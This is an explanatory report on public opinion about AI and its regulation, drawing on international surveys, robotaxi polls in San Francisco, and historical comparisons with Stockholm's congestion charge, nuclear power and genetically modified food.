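Several studies have found that people who trust AI, or the institutions around it, see less risk in it. Brauner and colleagues cite a 17-country survey from February 2023 in which trust in AI depended heavily on institutional safeguards. General trust in other people seems to matter less, as it didn't help predict how participants in the German study judged AI.

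It is harder to predict how trust affects demand for regulation. Someone who trusts the government might want it to write strict rules, or might assume that it is already handling the matter. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms made a significant difference to whether people thought AI required regulation. Those results could mean that trust is irrelevant, or that it makes some people more likely to want regulation and others less likely.

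### Fear for jobs

Self-interest is the simplest explanation for attitudes to AI. A translator who expects AI to take her clients has good reason to oppose it, while the owner of a translation agency may favour it because she expects it to lower her costs.

The evidence that self-interest shapes attitudes to AI is weaker than one might expect. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between people's occupation and their support for regulation. They suggest that worry about jobs extends well beyond the occupations most at risk. But people who expected AI to affect them personally put more weight on safety, so these expectations may matter more than current occupation.

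South Korea shows that people can expect AI to cost jobs and still feel fairly relaxed about it. In 2026, about 70% or more of South Koreans told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Yet in 2025 only 16% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share among 25 countries, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Perhaps many South Koreans expect other people to lose their jobs, as many Americans seem to, or think the gains from AI will make up for the losses.

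Young people have the most working years ahead of them, so self-interest should make them especially sensitive to AI's threat to jobs. In Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026), the share of Swedes under 35 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 24% to 45% in one year, compared with a rise from 36% to 43% among those aged 50 and over. Concern also grew among young people in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. In several countries, including Canada, France, India and Indonesia, young adults were more likely than older ones to expect job losses.

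But young people have also heard much more about AI. In Spain, 67% of adults under 35 had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 16% of those aged 50 and over. Some older people may be calmer only because they know less. Under-35s were also more likely than older adults to be mainly excited about AI, so they aren't simply more afraid of it.

### Why demand for rules can fall without greater tolerance

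Polls often ask whether the government should do more to regulate AI. The answer depends on what the government has already done as well as on what people want. Christopher Wlezien (1995) described this in *The Public as Thermostat* with a simple equation:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it has, and R is the relative demand for more. A thermostat works similarly, turning on the heat only while the room is colder than the set temperature. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending. When spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further.

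Suppose that AI regulation runs from 0, meaning no rules, to 10, meaning a total ban. The public prefers a 6 but the law is at 2, so demand for more regulation is 4. If parliament then passes a law that raises regulation to 5, demand falls to 1, even though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

| Situation | Preferred policy (P*) | Actual policy (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 2 | 4 |
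| Parliament passes a stricter law | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| The public becomes more tolerant instead | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In both of the last two rows, a poll on whether the government should do more would show the same fall in demand. Demand falls in one case because people have mostly got the fairly strict rules they still want, and in the other because they have stopped wanting them. If Parliament mistook the first case for the second and repealed its law, demand would jump back to 4. Falling demand for rules is therefore poor evidence that people have become more tolerant of AI. Asking about a specific protection over several years, such as whether a person should have to review every refused loan, would give better evidence.

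Demand can also rise when neither the law nor people's values have changed. If AI systems become more powerful, people may feel that the same level of safety requires stricter rules, which raises P*. The thermostat also only works if people notice what the government does, so even a strict law won't reduce demand if it gets no attention.

### What the international surveys found

International surveys give different impressions of how people outside the United States feel about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), which presents the same poll, notes high levels of worry in Western countries. Pew also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and in 34 of them people tended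 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The Gallup and Pew results are compatible, because someone can feel positive about AI and still expect it to replace workers.

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones. The figures are medians, meaning that half of the countries in each group scored higher and half scored lower:

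| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22% | 34% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% |

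People in middle-income countries were less worried but no more excited. Part of the difference in worry comes from people who have no opinion yet. Leaving out those who were unsure about jobs, roughly 71% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income countries expected losses. The gap shrinks from 19 points to about 16, so uncertainty explains only a little of it. (This is approximate, because the medians for different answers may come from different countries.)

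Pew's previous survey, in 25 countries in 2025, also found little excitement about AI. A median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

Ipsos finds more excitement and more nervousness about AI than Pew does because it asks about them in separate questions, much as Quinnipiac does in the United States. In the 30-country survey reported in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 52% of respondents said products that use AI excited them and 53% said such products made them nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) again found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness, often in the same people.

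Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the countries most excited about AI in the 30-country Ipsos survey. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), also places Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic. Its example is that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. This doesn't measure optimism, since people may dread the change they expect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a better measure, also from Ipsos. The share of people who thought AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks grew in many of the 30 countries between 2022 and 2025.

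Some people use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% used AI although most people didn't trust it.

Unlike these surveys, a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between different kinds of rules for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Participants saw pairs of proposals that varied at random in three ways: whether the goal was innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

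Across all seven countries, a proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be someone's choice if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The other two features each made about a quarter as much difference. The 12 points understate the preference somewhat, because in some pairs both proposals had the same goal and the goal couldn't decide the choice. The countries differed considerably:

| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should write the rules | Level of the rules |
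|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strong | Governments | International |
| Germany | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker | Firms, by a small margin | International |
| South Africa | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not statistically clear | Governments | National |

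In China, participants leaned slightly towards safety, but the result is too weak to rely on. If they had no real preference, a lean at least that large would still turn up by chance about 7 times in 100.

### Are people in China and other fast-growing economies really more optimistic?

The optimism may come from who answers the surveys. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries where many people lack internet access, its respondents tend to be more urban, educated and well-off than the population as a whole. For example, if 60% of a country is online, and 70% of those people are excited about AI compared with 40% of everyone else, an online survey would show 70% excited, but the true figure would be 58%.

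Pew's results suggest that sampling affects how excited about AI middle-income countries appear to be. Pew used national samples, reached people by telephone, in person and online (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026), and found middle-income countries no more excited than rich ones. The comparison with other surveys is imperfect because Pew also asked a different question and didn't survey China.

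Online samples can't fully explain the difference between middle-income and rich countries. In many middle-income countries, Pew found that richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them were unsure. An online survey that over-represents them should therefore exaggerate fears about jobs as well as enthusiasm. Middle-income countries were also less concerned than rich ones in Pew's national samples. The difference predates ChatGPT, too. Brauner and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people, in which excitement dominated in India, Brazil and Nigeria while worry dominated in the United States, Canada and Australia.

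Another possible explanation is that people whose living standards have risen quickly alongside new technology expect AI to continue the trend. In the 30-country Ipsos survey, the countries most excited about AI tended to be the ones where most people thought it would help their economy. But the affect heuristic could produce the same pattern, because people who like AI for any reason are likely to predict good economic results from it.

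The regulation experiment offers some independent evidence that economic growth matters as well as income. The preference for safety was weakest in China and India, which have grown fast, and somewhat stronger in Brazil and South Africa, which have grown slowly in recent years. All four are middle-income countries, so income alone would not explain the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg also consider a desire for technology-driven growth a plausible reason for the Chinese and Indian results. But seven countries are too few to confirm it, because China and India differ from Brazil and South Africa in many other ways.

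Pew compared its results with countries' income per person, not with how fast their economies had grown. Income was closely related to whether people expected job losses, but much less to how concerned or excited they were. Growth may also matter, but no survey here measured its effect directly. It can't explain sudden changes like the one among young Swedes, since a country's economic history doesn't change in a year.

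Trust in government is the remaining explanation, and it has the least direct evidence. People in some poorer countries, including Pakistan and Bangladesh, do have high trust in their governments to manage AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no difference to support for regulation, but they compared only people within the same country, so their finding doesn't rule out an effect between countries.

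The studies of China are small or rely on online volunteers. Brauner and colleagues compared 60 people in China with 52 in Germany and found the Chinese participants more optimistic about AI's benefits to society. They recruited people who were easy to reach, so the result may not apply to either country as a whole. They also cite a 2022 study by Sindermann and colleagues in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than German ones but feared it just as much. Chinese respondents might also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, in which case surveys there would overstate support for it.

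People in China are more enthusiastic about AI, but they seem no less keen to see it regulated. In the seven-country survey, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and Chinese participants wanted governments rather than technology firms to write the rules.

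## Do people warm to AI once they use it and see its benefits?

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and most of those users say the tools make them more productive. But more than twice as many Americans expect AI to harm society as expect it to help. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report both findings in *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults that February.

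The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in 2026, and about a quarter now use one every day. Pew changed the question in 2026, but that probably explains only part of the rise. The share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 while the wording of that question stayed the same, then reached 44% in 2026 with new wording. Over the same years, the share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI barely moved.

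### Liking the tool, fearing the technology

Pew asked chatbot users what the tools do for them. The results are percentages of all adults:

| Effect of using chatbots on | Helps | Hurts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| How informed they are | 28% | 5% | 16% |
| Creativity | 21% | 11% | 17% |
| Happiness | 8% | 5% | 36% |
| Relationships | 6% | 7% | 35% |

The table includes the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots, so it understates how satisfied users are. About 61% of users say chatbots help their productivity, and 10% say they hurt it. But the benefits are narrow, as nearly three-quarters of users say chatbots make no difference to their happiness.

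Forty percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. The 30% of adults who credit chatbots with helping their productivity must therefore include at least 14% of all adults, or nearly half the group, who don't expect AI to be good for society on the whole.

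Much of this gap seems to come from comparing chatbots today with AI over two decades. A bookkeeper can save an hour a day on invoices and still suspect that her firm won't need bookkeepers in 2046. On productivity, "helps" leads "hurts" by 25 points. On AI's long-run effects, negative answers lead by 8 points for people personally and by 24 for society. The largest swing, 33 points, is therefore between productivity and long-run personal effects. Some of that swing comes from people who don't use chatbots, who predicted the long-run effects but had no productivity effects to report.

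The rest of the gap may exist because users experience the benefits directly but not the wider harms. A job applicant can write more cover letters with a chatbot, but once every applicant does the same, employers receive piles of polished letters they can't tell apart, and nobody gains an advantage. Applicants notice the time they save, but they have to learn about the wider effect from the news or work it out for themselves. Privacy harms are also easy to miss, because a chatbot can leak a user's data and still write good emails. In the Pew survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to make it more secure.

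Many people haven't noticed a benefit from AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, which ended on 2 March 2026, 47% found AI very or somewhat useful in their daily lives and 53% found it not very or not at all useful. Only 12% called it very useful. Men under 45 were the most likely to find it useful (66%), while 67% of voters aged 65 and over did not. The claim that visible benefits reduce opposition hasn't yet been properly tested among the 53%.

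In the Fox poll, finding AI useful was not clearly linked to fearing it less. In households with incomes below $50,000, 61% found AI of little or no use and 59% were extremely or very concerned that it would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. That fits the idea that people who benefit from AI fear it less. But Republicans were almost as worried (58%), and Republicans under 45 were among the groups most likely to find AI useful.

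### Do the heaviest users dislike AI most?

Younger Americans use AI more than older ones and are more pessimistic about it. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the same groups, 37% and 28% expect it to have a negative effect on them personally. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT.

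Sheera (2026), in *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals*, described this pattern in a way that is easy to misread. A finding about age groups doesn't show that individual users dislike AI more than non-users do. These invented figures match Pew's totals for the effect on society, although users are less negative than non-users in both age groups:

| Age group | Share who use chatbots | Negative among users | Negative among non-users | Negative overall |
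|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 70% | 40% | 66% | 48% |
| 50 and over | 30% | 27% | 41% | 37% |

A late 2025 survey of young Americans suggests that people may warm to AI as they use it. Heavy users were more hopeful about their careers than other young people, according to Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025), though Axios noted that the survey couldn't show whether using AI had made anyone more hopeful. Among all respondents, 55% saw AI as a threat to their career, and only 21% were more excited than concerned.

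Young people's gloom about AI may come from their position in the labour market rather than from using it. Sheera mentions that in 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by about 2030. A 22-year-old looking for her first job has more reason to worry about that than a 60-year-old accountant. For people already in work, using AI may make the threat feel closer. Workers who use generative AI more on the job tend to be more afraid of losing that job to AI, even when compared with people in similar occupations.

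### What familiarity did before ChatGPT

Researchers studied the effect of familiarity before chatbots became popular. They used a large academic election survey to ask 1,000 American adults in 2018, and 1,000 in 2020, how much they supported AI in self-driving vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. In 2020 they also scored people's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether they used AI at home or work, whether they thought of themselves as using algorithms when services suggested films or music, and how they did on two factual questions about AI.

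People with high scores were more supportive than people with low ones by about 10% for surgery, 9% for vehicles and 6% for cyber defence. Familiarity made no clear difference for weapons. Experience of using AI mattered for the results, but getting the factual questions right did not. (The researchers admit that the questions may have been too hard.)

Experience of handing a task to someone else seemed to matter even more. Support for self-driving vehicles was 42% among people who had never used a ride-hailing app and more than 60% among those who had, however often they used one. A large difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, urban living and familiarity with AI. They argue that someone who already lets a stranger drive has less to give up by letting software do it. Alternatively, people who are relaxed about risk may be keener on both.

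The same theory predicts that people will resist automating a task they do themselves, so in this respect familiarity should lower support. The evidence for this is weak. Support for self-driving vehicles averaged 2.52 on a four-point scale among people without a driving licence and 2.37 among licence holders, but only 123 people had no licence and the difference could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that people were more willing to support self-driving vehicles in general than to ride in one (2.41 against 2.19 in 2020). The opposite seems true of chatbots, which many people use despite doubts about AI as a whole.

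### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are the clearest everyday example of a visible AI benefit, because anyone on the street can see whether they stop for pedestrians. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, dominates the business in the United States.

In August 2023, 48 Hills' *Cruise and Waymo are finding widespread opposition* (2023) reported that San Francisco was, unusually, not impressed by a new technology. The polls agreed at first and then changed a great deal. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) gives results from two surveys that asked the city's voters whether they supported letting driverless cars carry passengers on its roads:

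| Answer | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours robotaxis, so its enthusiasm deserves some scepticism, but the survey question is neutral and the 23-point rise in support is far too large to be chance. When the 2025 survey asked supporters why, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 18% said the service was dependable or efficient, and 16% said it was safer than ride-hailing. Only 12% called it the way of the future. Most of these reasons concern what the cars do now, as we would expect if the first claim were true, though people may have picked up the reasons after changing their minds.

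"Support" in that poll means willingness to authorise the cars, which people can have without liking them much. In a 2026 poll of 1,077 San Francisco voters for the San Francisco Chronicle, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings, Mass Transit reported. Moderates favoured the cars by 54% to 10%, while progressives leaned against them by 30% to 25%, with 43% conflicted, though both groups see the same cars in the same city.

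Americans elsewhere are less favorable toward robotaxis. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of people in areas with Waymo service thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% of people outside them. Smaller shares of parents would let a child ride in one, 30% in Waymo areas and 12% elsewhere. Waymo doesn't choose its cities at random, so some of the gap may have existed before service began. The San Francisco polls are more convincing because they compare opinion in the same city over time.

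Benefits won't persuade everyone. In a poll TechYes reported in 2026, 32% of consumers said they would prefer a human driver even if robotaxis were safe and cheaper.

### What riding in one does

People who have ridden in a robotaxi trust the technology far more than people who haven't. J.D. Power, a consumer research company, surveyed riders and non-riders in five American cities in 2024, along with a national sample. According to InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis*, 76% of riders felt confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. Among non-riders the figure was 34% in cities with robotaxis and 20% in the general population.

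The ride doesn't explain the whole difference, because people who are nervous about robotaxis tend not to book them. J.D. Power's smaller 2023 study, of 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, gives some idea of how much this matters. In it, 51% of riders said they had high trust before the ride and kept it, 47% said they gained trust during the ride, and 2% said they lost some, AutoInformed reported. These figures rely on riders accurately remembering how they felt beforehand.

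Riders also learned less about safety than those figures suggest. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Taxi Concerns Revealed by JD Power Survey*, nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders in the 2023 study did not believe self-driving vehicles were safer than humans. That is reasonable, because serious crashes are so rare that a passenger could ride every day for years without learning which kind of driver has fewer. A smooth trip shows that the car can drive, but comparing its safety with a human's takes statistics from millions of miles. In July, Axios (2026) reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had made such a comparison and found that Waymo's cars were involved in fewer crashes than human drivers. That finding came a year after the San Francisco poll, so it can't have caused the change there.

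### Who still objects

People who drive for a living have little reason to care how comfortable driverless cars are for passengers. Mass Transit reported that much of the lobbying for tighter limits on Waymo comes from unions that represent ride-hail drivers. In November 2025 a San Francisco supervisor held a Teamsters-backed rally against driverless cars, according to GrowSF, which opposed the rally. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a local blog post, reports that before Waymo's planned launch in the city, transit authorities, drivers and labour groups objected to possible job losses and to California law, which gives cities no power to oversee the service.

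San Francisco's leaders have come to welcome self-driving cars. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles To Market Street* presents them as part of the plan to revive downtown, and San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026) announced airport trips that January. But some resistance remains, which Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) attributes to concerns about how the cars drive, data privacy and jobs. During power cuts one December, hundreds of Waymos stopped at junctions because they couldn't cope without traffic lights.

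Robotaxis show that a city can come to accept AI doing a whole job without a human at the wheel. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would accept giving up human direction, because the authorities can still restrict the service. California's regulators, for example, have barred Waymo from carrying unaccompanied children despite growing demand.

### Does use change minds, or do AI's supporters use it more?

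AI users could view AI more favourably because using it changed their minds, or because people who already favoured it were quicker to try it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that Americans' concerns about AI were linked to whether they had used a tool such as ChatGPT, but a one-time survey can't show which came first. Panel studies and experiments can, but there are few of either.

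The most useful panel study comes from Denmark. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, asked 5,899 people about AI in health care in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024. By then 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT. The share who thought AI's benefits in health care outweighed its risks changed like this:

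| Group | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 61.5% | 55.7% | −5.8 points |
| Had not used it | 35.1% | 29.3% | −5.8 points |

People who later became users were already 26 points more favourable than non-users before ChatGPT existed, and the gap was the same two years later. On these figures, the whole gap exists because people who already viewed AI more favourably were more likely to start using it.

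Isaksen and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, because they compare people who gave the same answer in 2022. Among those who were unsure then, 29% of ChatGPT users saw mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. The difference persisted after adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes. Using ChatGPT could have changed undecided people's views, but the difference could also arise without any such effect, because people's survey answers vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who usually leans towards AI might say "don't know" one year and return to her usual view the next, and future users were more likely than non-users to lean that way in 2022. The participants were also about 65 on average, and only 13% of the users used ChatGPT often, so the study provides little evidence about young people who use it all day.

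Experiments avoid the selection problem. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general. It was also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

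This experiment is the best evidence that using AI softens opposition, and it suggests that use also reduces demand for some rules. Participants' fear for their own jobs did not change, but their support for government retraining rose, as though they expected AI to help them and hurt others. However, the experiment lasted only about half an hour, the researchers asked their questions immediately afterwards, and every participant already had a ChatGPT account. Haslberger and colleagues think complete beginners would have reacted more strongly, which is plausible, but people who have avoided ChatGPT on principle might not warm to it after half an hour.

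People may warm to AI for reasons other than its usefulness. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had participants use ChatGPT in three 20-minute laboratory sessions. Using it raised their acceptance of AI, but guided exploration with no practical goal raised it more than other kinds of use. Some participants also came away with uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do. If that result holds up, part of the warming in short experiments is fascination, which could wear off.

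Longer studies offer some hints that people warm to AI as they use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, but they were judging that chatbot, not AI's place in society. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. They reported growing more dependent on AI, while their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative ones from 3.45 to 3.17. The sample is small, but the pattern looks more like people getting used to AI than growing fond of it.

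Good or bad experiences with AI may also leave people's political views about it unchanged. In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and randomly told them that either an algorithm or a human had assigned their task. Some got the better-paid task they wanted and others didn't. About 1,500 people completed a later survey on whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. Having an algorithm as a boss didn't change their answers, whether it had treated them well or badly, although it had made them put less effort into the work. Reading experts' comments on AI's benefits during the task did raise support slightly, and the increase was still present several days later.

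## What happened to public resistance when earlier technologies showed their benefits?

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, argued that societies tolerate more risk from a technology when its benefits are larger and when people choose the risk themselves. If he was right, opposition to AI should fall as its benefits grow.

### Starr's rule and its tests

Starr took no polls. He compared accident records with estimates of what each activity was worth in dollars, and assumed that people had accepted the risks they were living with. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out his two best-known results. The first is that acceptable risk (R) grows with roughly the third power of the benefit (B):

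R ∝ B³

If a technology becomes twice as beneficial, people should therefore tolerate about eight times (2³) as much risk from it. The second result is that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station.

Starr attached caveats to these figures, but others often quoted them as laws. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to his data, tolerated risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about 6 for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then raise the tolerated risk about 3.5 times for voluntary risks and 64 times for involuntary ones, so no single factor such as 1,000 could separate the two. The involuntary curve also rested on just three usable points: cars, airliners and electric power. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another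 reasonable method gave about $100.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested the idea by directly asking 76 people, recruited through the League of Women Voters in Oregon, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits and others the risks. Everyone then said whether each item was safe enough and, if it wasn't, how many times safer it should be. The researchers divided an item's risk rating by that number to get its acceptable risk.

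In half of their answers, people said an item should be safer, which undermines Starr's assumption that people accept whatever they live with. But his main idea got some support, because acceptable risk was higher for more beneficial items. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for only 10% to 18% of the variation in acceptable risk.

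Even that link may not be real. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013 and found correlations of −0.19 and −0.12, neither clearly different from zero. The share of "should be safer" answers had also fallen, from 50% to 26%. The two samples differed, but Fox-Glassman and Weber think the drop more likely happened because regulation and better engineering had made many of the technologies safer. So resistance to a technology can also fade because its makers fix what people objected to.

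### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm charges drivers for crossing the boundary of its inner city on weekdays. The charge is more a policy than a technology, although it relies on cameras that read number plates. It is a useful comparison because its benefits appeared within weeks and researchers surveyed residents before and after it was introduced.

Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion charges*, recounts that the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election not to introduce road tolls. That promise was broken after the election, when the Green party demanded a trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and got one. Opponents called for a referendum, confident that they would win, but the vote was set for after the trial.

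The trial ran from January to July 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2 per crossing, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%. That September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it became permanent in August 2007. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, gives the share of people in six surveys who would vote for it, leaving out those who didn't know:

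| Survey | Would vote for the charge |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, shortly before the trial | 34% |
| 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

Shorter queues do not seem to explain why people changed their minds about the charge. If they did, more people should have come to believe that it reduced congestion. That belief became somewhat more common in 2006 but then stopped growing, and by 2010 it was back to about its 2004 level, while support for the charge stayed high. Support had more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, and it rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid it often.

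Eliasson concludes that belief in the benefits can't be the main reason for the change. His evidence is strong on congestion, but the survey question didn't cover other benefits. Someone who liked the cleaner air, or the new roads the revenue would fund, could still say the charge had no effect on congestion.

*The Stockholm congestion charges – five years on* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) offers several other explanations for the change in opinion. The charge may have disrupted people's lives less than they had feared. They may have stopped fighting something that looked inevitable, or got used to the idea of paying for road space. The press also became friendlier, with the share of positive newspaper articles rising from 3% before the trial to 42% during it, although this could be a result of the change in opinion as well as a cause.

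People did not reliably remember changing their minds. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but in a 2007 survey only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. Drivers also failed to notice most of the change in their own habits. They reported cuts equal to 5–10% of private car trips across the boundary, but the actual fall was around 30%.

This means opposition to AI could fade even if people saw little benefit, simply because the technology had become normal. It also makes asking people how their views have changed less reliable than asking them the same question at two different times.

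Public support for Sweden's congestion charges fell after the charges increased. In January 2016 Stockholm raised its peak charge by 75% and began charging on a bypass that had been free. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson, 2018) reports that support then fell after almost a decade of growth. In Gothenburg, which introduced its own charge in 2013, support rose at first and fell after an increase in 2015. Gothenburg had less congestion before the charge, and most of its residents lose more from the charge than they gain.

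Gothenburg also held a referendum, in September 2014, after more than a year and a half of congestion charging. About 57% voted against the charge. The result wasn't binding, and the city kept the charge because it had committed the money to road and rail projects. So people may still reject something after trying it, and by then the government may depend on it too much to give it up.

### Nuclear power

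Nuclear power stations have supplied electricity to millions of homes since the 1960s, but public support for them still collapsed after accidents. In CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It fell to 34% in 1986, after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. By 2008 it had recovered to 57%, but dropped to 43% in March 2011, just after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

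The type of risk explains this pattern better than the number of deaths, since nobody died in the immediate aftermath of Three Mile Island. Fischhoff and colleagues had found that people judge risks largely by how much they dread them and how unfamiliar they seem. In the 2013 study by Fox-Glassman and Weber, nuclear power had the highest ratings of all 30 items for dread and for the chance that a mishap would be fatal. Participants also rated it the least voluntary and least controllable risk.

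Respondents ranked nuclear power ninth of the 30 items for benefit to society. But they wanted it to be about 2.5 times safer, whereas they thought electric power in general was nearly safe enough already. Electricity from gas or wind works just as well in the home, so a household has no particular reason to be grateful for a reactor.

Support has since recovered again. In Gallup's polls, 62% of respondents favoured nuclear energy as a source of electricity in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Fukushima can't account for most of the dip, as support was still 57% a year after the accident. Gallup linked the 2016 low to cheap fuel, which made energy seem less of a problem. The recovery came as energy prices jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and as more politicians promoted nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. People seem to value the benefit of nuclear power more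 when energy is scarce.

Governments can take much longer than the public to reverse course. Germany decided after Fukushima to close its reactors by 2022 and shut the last three in April 2023. By then, 59% of Germans thought the phase-out was wrong, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD.

### Genetically modified food

Genetic modification (GM) changes a plant's DNA in the laboratory, for example so that soya beans survive a weedkiller. This helps farmers, but British or German shoppers get bread or chocolate that tastes the same as before and costs about the same.

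Shoppers did buy one early GM food that saved them money. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled tins of purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were cheaper for their size than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them in three years.

Trust then collapsed in March 1996, when the British government admitted, after years of reassurance, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it made official promises about food safety harder to believe. Later that year, American GM soya began arriving in Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't easily avoid it. Campaigns and hostile newspaper coverage followed. By 1999, British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand foods, and the tomato purée had disappeared from the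 shelves. It was still a few pence cheaper, but that wasn't enough to outweigh the new suspicion.

The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and then introduced strict labelling rules. Even with labels, opposition grew slightly. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of Europeans who wanted to encourage GM food fell from 27% in 2005 to 23% in 2010, while the share who disagreed rose from 57% to 61%. Few GM foods were on sale by then, so most people had no experience that might have changed their minds.

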